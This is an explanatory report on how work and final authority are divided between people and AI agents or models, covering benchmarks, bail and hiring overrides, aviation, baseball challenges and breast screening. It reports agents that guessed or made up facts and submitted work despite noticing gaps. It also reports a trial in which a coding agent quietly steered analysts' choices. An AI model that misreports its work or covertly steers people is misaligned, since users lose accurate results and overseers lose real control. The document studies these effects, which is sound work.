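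The agent could put questions to a simulated person, played by another language model that had a list of the gaps. If a question was aimed at a particular gap, the model supplied the missing fact, and otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would have missed most of the gaps.

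The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, both when it was given all the facts and when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database tasks, facts supplied | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, facts supplied | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
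| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The drop is large partly because an agent had to close every gap to solve a task. If it found each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts and would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. Missing two gaps in five is a serious weakness, but less serious than the fall from 91% to 39% suggests.

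Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions themselves. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that hit a gap. They combine the two as:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that closes four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has 80% recall and 8% precision. Its score is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking many questions if few of them are relevant.

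The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly continued with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked between six and seven broad questions per database task. Claude sometimes noticed that something was wrong but submitted the work anyway instead of asking, so noticing a gap and acting on it seem to be separate skills. The researchers blamed this behaviour for eight of the 20 database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up.

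Both skills can be taught. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions on programming work, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 tasks.

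Commercial models have since improved quickly. GPT-5.5 had the best result in the original paper's full ranking, at 29%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%. In a follow-up, Trinh, Luu and colleagues put the score at 80% to 90% when models are given all the facts, so most of the gap has closed within a year. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models, such as Claude Code and Codex, which the original tests did not use.

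The benchmark is not enough to conclude that agents now know when to ask. Every task lacks some information, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids asking when nothing is missing. The simulated person also answers immediately, never gets tired and has nothing else to do.

### When is a question worth an interruption?

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one busy person oversees several agents. Each agent has a job with one missing fact. In each period, an agent can search the records for the fact or work on other parts of the job. It can also send the person a question, and can withdraw it if a search finds the fact first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

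The simplest case is an agent with nothing left to do except find the missing fact, where a single search would settle whether the records contain it. Let p be the probability that they do, and a the probability that the person is free in a given period. Let w be the cost of one period's delay, s the cost of a search, n the cost of notifying the person, and r the cost of the person's time in replying. The agent can go on searching after it asks. The rule for asking straight away then comes to:

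ask first if (1 − p) × w + a × s > p × (n + a × r)

The left side is what asking first saves. If the records are empty, the agent avoids one period of delay on average, and if the person answers at once, it avoids the search. The right side is what asking first wastes when the records already contain the answer, namely a notification and, if the person was free, a reply. The deferral threshold for scans also depended on a trade-off, between a gain in accuracy and the burden of asking. Here the person's answer is always right, and only time and attention matter.

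Suppose w, n and r are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is free half the time. If the records have a 50% chance of holding the answer, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.75, so the agent should search first. If that chance is below about 42%, the agent should ask the person instead.

If the agent still has one period of other work to do, the left side increases by p × a × w, because the person can reply while the agent works. In the example it rises to 0.80, so the agent should now ask first. Other work therefore gives the agent more reason to ask, although one might expect it to give less. The person also then answers more often, in 75% of cases instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people, which is close to the conclusion of the maze study.

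When searches can miss what is there, each failure makes the next one less promising. An agent that has already asked should keep searching while the person is busy only as long as:

chance that the next search succeeds × (r + w/a) > s

The term in brackets is what a successful search saves: the reply and the expected wait for it. Suppose the costs are the same, there is a 60% chance that the records hold the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has about a 2% chance, so the agent should stop searching and wait.

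When several agents need a person's help, which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. For example, agent A may have an urgent job whose missing fact is probably in the records, while agent B has a less urgent job whose missing fact probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If agent C is also waiting for a fact that only the person knows, the person should answer B first while A searches the records, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to help C. If each agent scored its question using only its own job, A and B would be ranked in the same order in both cases, and that order would be wrong in one of them.

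Wang and colleagues' solution calculates how much each pair of jobs would delay each other by sharing one person, then adds up those delays. In 864 simulated sets of three or four jobs, its average cost was 0.07% higher than the best possible policy's and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, including always asking and searching once before asking. In a test with real agents on purchasing tasks, when the person's time was scarce and searches were expensive, its cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored the other agents. That result comes from ten sets of jobs and varied widely among them. When the person was always free and searches were expensive, the two policies had the same cost.

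The model assumes that agents know when a fact is missing and never guess. In HiL-Bench, the main problems were that agents failed to notice missing facts and that they guessed. The rule therefore helps only agents that already detect missing facts well.

### Authority and accountability along a chain

An agent can also delegate work to other agents. The hospital's agent might give the database changes to a second agent, which asks a third to test them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as transferring authority to act and responsibility for the result, as well as dividing up the work, and sets out how to transfer both.

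Each time an agent passes on part of its job, it should grant access only to what that part needs. For example, the testing agent might be allowed to read a copy of the patient database but not change the original. A mistake or break-in at the end of the chain then can't reach everything the first agent could.

Responsibility should not shrink when agents delegate work. If the first agent hires a second, which hires a third, the second is still responsible for the third's work. The first agent usually can't watch the third directly, so the second checks the third's work and signs a report on it, and the first checks that report. Tomašev and colleagues add that an outside body should certify the second agent's ability to check the work.

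That last condition matters because a signature shows who approved the work but not whether it is any good. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. A chain of such reviewers would produce a complete and accurate record of approvals for software that doesn't work. Under the framework, jobs should be split until someone can verify the result of each part, for instance with automatic tests. This looks like a better safeguard than any agent's opinion of another.

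Long chains of agents also weaken the link to the person who started them. Each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through the whole chain unchallenged. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. Software can't pay damages, so in practice a company or an insurer would have to cover any liability the agent accepts.

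Where an agent should stop to ask a person depends mostly on whether its next action can be undone. The hospital's agent can draft a thousand letters without asking anyone, because staff can delete them, but a person should approve sending them. People who get too many approval requests, however, click through them without reading. The paper borrows the term *moral crumple zone* for an arrangement that puts a person in the chain to take the blame without giving them real control over the outcome. A manager who receives 200 approval requests a day, each with a confident summary from an agent, is close to that position.

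The framework is a set of proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment that tests them.

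## Who should have the last word when person and machine disagree?

A radiologist and a model reading the same scan will sometimes disagree, so the hospital needs a rule for settling on an answer. It can let the radiologist override the model, let the model override the radiologist, or have a third party decide. A less familiar rule lets the radiologist's decision stand unless someone appeals to the model, and limits the number of appeals. The hospital can also combine the two answers with a formula that weights them by confidence.

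These rules require different things of the people and machines involved.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The person may override | She must recognise the cases in which she is right and the machine is wrong |
| The machine prevails | Nobody needs self-knowledge during the case, but whoever sets the rule must know that the machine is more reliable on cases of this kind |
| A third party arbitrates | Neither side needs self-knowledge, but the arbitrator must be able to tell which side is right |
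| Limited appeals | People must know which of their doubts are strongest, because a failed appeal uses up a chance |
| Weighting by confidence | Both sides must state confidence that matches their accuracy |

In the earlier example of 100 scans, the radiologist and the model disagree on 30, and the model is right on 20 of those. If the model always prevails, the team gets 80 scans right. If the radiologist may override the model, does so on 12 of the 30, and is right on eight of those, the team gets 84. If she picks the 12 at random, she will be right on about four, and the team gets 76. On yes-or-no questions, overriding raises accuracy only if she is right more than half the times she does it. Since she is right on only a third of all the disagreements, this depends on her choosing well which ones to override.

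### Weighting answers by confidence

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues proposed a statistical model for combining a person's confidence with a machine's. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the model implies conditions under which a person and a machine together do better than several people or several machines.

The basic idea is to turn each side's confidence into odds and multiply them. Suppose cancer and no cancer are equally likely beforehand, and the two sides' errors are independent:

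- Radiologist 60% sure of cancer, model 90% sure of no cancer: 1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6, or a 14% chance of cancer.
- Radiologist 95% sure of cancer, model 90% sure of no cancer: 19 × 1/9 = 2.1, or a 68% chance of cancer.

With only two possible answers, the formula always favours the more confident side's answer, so it adds only a measure of how sure the team should be. With three or more, it can favour an answer that neither side ranked first. Suppose the radiologist gives 50% to a cyst, 45% to a benign tumour and 5% to cancer, while the model gives 5%, 45% and 50%. Multiplying each pair of figures and rescaling the results to total 100% makes a benign tumour 80% likely.

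The formula is reliable only if stated confidence matches accuracy. If the radiologist is right only 75% of the time when she says 95%, her odds should be 3 instead of 19. The chance of cancer in the second example then falls from 68% to 25%, and the model's answer should be used. Errors of this size are common. In Xu and colleagues' test of online workers and a language model, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points for the people and 18 for the model. Adjusting both against past answers cut the gaps to between 4 and 8 points, but the team still gained almost nothing.

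A working version also has to account for evidence the person and machine share, or it will repeat the error of correlation neglect. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) adapts a Bayesian model that estimates how closely the person's confidence tracks the machine's. The model also learns what a person's rough ratings mean, so people can say "fairly sure" instead of giving a percentage. It has to learn all of this from past cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* points out that Steyvers and colleagues' theoretical results assume these quantities are known, and examines how uncertainty about them can make the gains harder to achieve. A hospital with a few hundred past readings per radiologist would have to guess some of the weights.

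### Judges who overrule a risk score

Most organisations skip the formula and give the person the last word. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides unusually detailed evidence on how well people use that authority. The study covers 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

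Bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In the city studied, the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk from facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

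A judge may overrule an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged the risk, or because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

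On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Comparing a judge with an algorithm is hard because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the same people. The comparison then depends on the ten people only the judge would release and the ten only the algorithm would release. If four of the judge's ten miss court or are rearrested, she did better than the algorithm only if more than four of the other ten would have done so. Because those ten were detained, her result could be anywhere from four cases worse than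 the algorithm's, if none of them would have, to six cases better, if all of them would have.

When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with the most extreme assumptions in each direction, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. The raw data alone therefore can't show whether none of the judges or nearly all of them did worse.

The researchers could narrow the range because the way the court assigned judges to shifts made it nearly random which judge a defendant got. People much like the ten detained defendants therefore also came before more lenient judges, who released them. For each level of risk, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already released most low-risk defendants, so the line did not have to extend far, and several ways of drawing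 it gave similar results.

The estimate still depends on that extension and on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct. The findings were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests when analyzed separately, and for defendants of different races and ages. That makes it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other goal.

The study provides good evidence that skilled judges exist, but its estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones were in the best tenth. It would therefore be hard to let only those judges overrule the algorithm.

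### Managers who overrule a job test

Hiring managers seem to have the same trouble as the judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could ignore it.

Turnover was the firms' main worry, since the median worker left after 99 days and spent part of that time in paid training. The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Workers hired after a firm adopted the test also stayed substantially longer than those hired before.

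The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow or red applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' ratings. These managers should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions only when they had learned something useful in an interview. They also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, since exceptions were not linked to higher productivity in the firms that recorded output per hour.

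The evidence compares managers, not individual exceptions, so some exceptions may have been excellent. The data also don't include job offers. A manager who offered the job to every green applicant, was turned down and then hired a yellow one would look like someone who ignored the test. As with bail, the firms never found out how long the rejected applicants would have stayed.

### Hotline staff who caught wrong scores

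The most encouraging evidence for letting people override an algorithm comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records from welfare, health and criminal-justice agencies. The tool labelled a report a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough. Staff then needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

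For some time, a fault caused the tool to read certain records as zero, so it displayed some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and looked at what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. Staff mostly missed scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

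This doesn't prove that staff realised the tool was malfunctioning. Staff who gave the score little weight and decided mainly from the call and the file would have produced much the same pattern. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable reports before. They most likely used the score as one piece of evidence among several, which limited the harm when it was wrong.

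The 57% also leaves room for improvement, because staff still investigated most of the families that were labelled by mistake, although some may have needed investigating for other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the corrected score as their standard, which is itself only a prediction.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The skilled and unskilled bail judges were surprisingly alike. They overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar politics and experience, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

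The skilled judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. The skilled judges did better than their imitation, so the additional information must have helped them. The other judges did worse than theirs, so they would have decided better without it.

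Some of that information was of little use. The less skilled judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little on warnings that pretrial staff had added to the file. They were also more influenced by recent events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. The survey evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the court records.

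A good override therefore requires information that the machine lacks, but that information is far from enough. Unlike most of the judges, the hotline staff could look up the correct records behind a wrong score, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The errors they had to catch were also easier to spot. A hotline worker only has to notice that a low score doesn't fit a long history of abuse reports, whereas a judge who overrules a working risk score has to predict a stranger's behaviour better than the score does.

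Organisations should therefore ask people to record their reason for each override. Someone can check a reason like "The file shows three earlier reports that weren't counted in the score", but not one like "I have a bad feeling about him". With enough recorded reasons, an organisation could find out which kinds of reasons tend to lead to correct overrides, even where it has too few cases to judge each person.

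Giving a person the last word also helps less once they have seen the machine's answer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), 1,338 people answered questions after seeing an AI's answer, confidence and explanation, while 283 answered alone. Two of the three tasks involved judging the sentiment of texts, and the third used questions from the law-school admission test. People with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone, but achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect selection between the two would have brought. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, where a human veto should have helped, people who had seen its answer did worse than people who hadn't. Asking people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's would at least preserve evidence of the disagreement.

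A recommendation can also change the consequences a person faces for disagreeing with it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing what judges risk when they make a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime, but a judge who overrules the algorithm bears the blame alone.

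### When there are only seconds to decide

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells the crew to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Less than a minute before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the crew got a TCAS instruction to climb, while the cargo plane's crew got one to descend and followed it. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the Russian crew kept descending. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on both planes.

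The controller did not know what the systems had told the two crews. The Russian crew had no clear rule about which instruction took priority, because international guidance and airline manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

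Besides favouring the more accurate party, the rule coordinates the two crews. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the cargo plane would probably have stayed level while the Russian jet passed below. Either convention would have been safer than letting each crew choose, however good their judgement, because neither could know what the other would decide.

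At close range, following TCAS is a better rule than following the controller. TCAS updates the positions of nearby aircraft about once a second, while a controller's radar data may be several seconds old. It also takes account of what the other plane's system is advising. A fixed rule also means the crew doesn't have to decide which to trust in the half-minute they have left. Engineers and regulators can compare the two options beforehand, with test data and plenty of time.

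The drawback is that nobody corrects the machine when it is wrong, except in the narrow case of danger to the aircraft. That is acceptable for a system with one well-tested task, but harder to justify for a mammogram model, because a second look takes minutes and the radiologist doesn't have to coordinate her answer with anyone in another hospital.

### A limited number of appeals

In baseball, if the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. The pitch is a strike if it did, which favours the pitcher, and a ball if it didn't, which favours the batter. Cameras can now measure where the pitch went, and in 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players use them to challenge the umpire's calls, under the Automated Ball-Strike System.

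The umpire still makes every call. Each team starts a game with two challenges, which only the batter, pitcher or catcher may use. The player must challenge right after the pitch, without help from the bench, by tapping his cap or helmet. The cameras' decision is final, and a team loses a challenge only if it fails.

The limit forces players to ask how sure they are. Let p be the chance of winning the challenge, g the value of getting the call reversed, and c the value of having a challenge left for later. A player should challenge when:

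p × g > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a spare challenge is worth 0.1 runs. If reversing the call would be worth 0.3 runs, because the bases are full, the player needs a 25% chance of success to break even. If it would be worth only 0.05 runs, he needs a 67% chance. A good challenger therefore has to weigh his own reliability and the state of the game in about a second. The New York Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, called it "a new muscle for players to learn".

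Players challenged 10,557 calls in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the cameras overturned 5,686 of them (54%), according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That rate is weak evidence of how accurate umpires are in general, because players chose to challenge calls they thought were wrong. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

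Catchers probably do better because they see the incoming pitch straight on from behind the plate, while a batter sees it from the side and a pitcher from 60 feet away. Batters and pitchers may also be more inclined to see what they hope for. But the gap doesn't measure self-knowledge alone, because by the formula above, a batter who challenges mainly when a lot is at stake should accept worse odds and will lose more often.

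For the same reason, aiming for a high success rate isn't always the best strategy. A catcher who wins four challenges in five may be letting many winnable calls go. Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the highest rate among catchers who made at least 75. Milwaukee's William Contreras won only 57%, but he made 185 challenges, more than any other catcher, and prevented the most runs, 5.2.

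The difference between teams was larger. Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from overturned calls over the season, and Cleveland lost 13.4. By the usual rule of thumb that ten runs are worth one win, that 30-run gap equals about three wins in a 162-game season. But the gap also depends on how well opponents challenged. A failed challenge leaves the original call in place, so a team's total can be negative only if it includes calls that its opponents got overturned. Cleveland's catcher Patrick Bailey ranked second in runs prevented, with 5.1, so the team's poor total must have come from elsewhere.

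Players also didn't challenge some calls they could have had overturned. FanGraphs' *The Untapped Keg of Overturnable Pitches* (2026) suggests that the Milwaukee Brewers could have produced more offence by challenging more of them. Some restraint is sensible, since a team that uses up its challenges early has none for the decisive pitch, but unused challenges have no value after the game. Players missed the other opportunities because they didn't recognise the umpire's mistakes in time.

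Players may already be getting better at challenging calls. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that batters won a larger share of their challenges in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams challenged more. If players had just become less cautious, their success rate should have fallen. But the playoffs involve few games and better teams, so the higher success rate could also be due to chance or a difference in who was playing.

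Limited appeals make sense only when the machine is accurate enough to settle disagreements and there is some reason not to let it make every decision. In baseball, the league wanted to keep human umpires while correcting their most consequential mistakes. If accuracy were all that mattered, the cameras would call every pitch. A hospital could not copy the rule directly, because no mammogram model identifies cancer as reliably as a camera tracks a ball.

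### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening has long used arbitration between human readers, so researchers can study what happens when a machine replaces one of them. In the MASAI trial, the AI influenced how many radiologists read each scan and supported them while they read, but it did not count as a reader. When an AI instead serves as the second reader, its reading can openly conflict with a radiologist's, and someone has to decide which is right.

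Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past scans of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. They compared the original pairs of human readers with pairs in which an AI system from Google replaced the second reader. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every case in which either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arrangements and could see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

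The researchers also knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. This partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes that made the bail judges hard to assess. If arbitrators cleared a woman who had a tumour, the tumour would usually have been found later, either between screenings (an interval cancer) or at the next round.

| | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
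| Interval cancers flagged before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers recalled after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's false alarms, along with most of its early detections. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, had calculated that, before arbitration, using the AI as second reader would raise the number of cancers found from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at centres that arbitrate every recall. In Warren and colleagues' study, the numbers after arbitration were 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could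 easily be due to chance.

Whether the arbitrators did well depends on how much more harm a missed cancer does than a false alarm. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms but also wrongly overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, so they avoided about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. Overruling the AI was worthwhile on balance if a missed cancer does as much harm as ten false alarms, as in the earlier example, but not if it does as much harm as 30. Some of the 93 cancers would have been hard to find even after a recall, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the tumour's location was on record.

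But in 24 of the 84, the AI had marked only the tumour, and the arbitrators still dismissed it. Earlier mammograms may help to explain this. The arbitrators had them for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the women they considered in the AI arrangement, and often said that the earlier images had changed their decision. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so earlier images are normally good evidence, and the AI did not use them. Here they may have led the arbitrators to dismiss slow-growing cancers that the AI had found.

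Arbitration also uses up some of the time that the AI saves. Replacing the second reader with the AI cut ordinary readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose scans the AI could not process. But the number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still fell by about 40%.

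### Do arbitrators treat the machine fairly?

In these studies, the arbitrators are colleagues of the human party. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI read each scan independently, can be used to check whether this matters. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to scans sent to a panel of radiologists for discussion, according to who had flagged them.

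| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Cancer found among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her scan as when only the AI had. Yet the 86 recalls based on the AI's flag alone found 19 cancers, while the 263 based on a single radiologist's flag found nine. When two radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not (third row), the panel recalled most of the women, 360 in all, and 351 of them turned out not to have cancer. The panel could have used the AI's failure to flag a scan as evidence against cancer.

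These figures suggest bias against the machine but don't prove it. A panel that applied the same standard to everyone could still produce different averages. The AI may, for example, have flagged a few obvious cancers and many trivial marks, in which case the panel was right to dismiss nearly all its flags. To show bias, one would need to know how many of the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged, and whom the panel did not recall, had cancer. Nobody knew this at the time of the study. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also acknowledge the AI may pick up signs less obvious to a radiologist. A panel would find it harder to endorse findings based on such signs.

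In general, letting people settle disagreements with a machine works badly when the machine is right for reasons they can't check, which is also when it has most to add. People do better when they can recognise the machine's mistake, such as a harmless calcium deposit that the AI has marked as suspicious.

Warren and colleagues suggest several remedies. The AI could take earlier mammograms into account, make fewer false marks and show how confident it is in each one. In their study, the AI displayed no scores, so arbitrators could not tell a strong warning from a weak one. Readers could also learn which of the AI's past warnings had turned out to be cancer. A bolder proposal is to recall women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. Arbitrators would still decide the other disagreements. Before adopting such a rule, a screening programme should use old scans with several years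 of follow-up to check that the AI's highest scores include the cancers that arbitrators tend to dismiss. If they include only the obvious ones, the rule would save some time but find few additional cancers.

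## What happens to the division of work once it is in use?

A hospital can decide who reads which scans and whose reading is final, then find a year later that the work no longer follows the plan. The radiologist who makes the final decision may mostly be approving the model's readings, and may have become worse at reading scans herself from lack of practice. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the hospital made the plan.

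### When deciding becomes approving

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of how much professionals decide for themselves when they work with an agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of estimating what a policy or treatment changes. Each had to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative subsidised for its members, and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

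They faced four choices on the way:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- compare how farms changed after enrolling, or compare enrolled farms with others after statistical adjustment
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers

A competent analyst could defend either option in each choice. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

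Analysts in the trial chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, where 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. Some of this was open persuasion. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time. But according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken any position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change.

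When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were not necessarily being dishonest, since people naturally give an argument they find convincing as their reason, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately.

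This happens without AI too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that in the Anthropic trial, too, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the AI agent's influence. With 50 people, though, only a large difference would have been visible.

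The evidence about the final recommendation is weaker. Herdagdelen and colleagues preregistered an analysis of whether the agent's preference about the recommendation changed what people recommended. The effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also preregistered a test of whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not significant (p = 0.110).

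In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The two results are compatible, because the earlier choices determine the estimate, and the estimate can determine the recommendation without further influence from the agent. But the difference between 61% and 82% is about ten people at most, and the researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance. This explanation of how an agent could steer a conclusion is plausible but needs a second trial.

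### Is it a fault to defer?

Most research on relying too much on machines measures how often people accept a wrong answer. Neither option was wrong here, so the 86% is not an error rate. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms arguably loses nothing by accepting the agent's choice.

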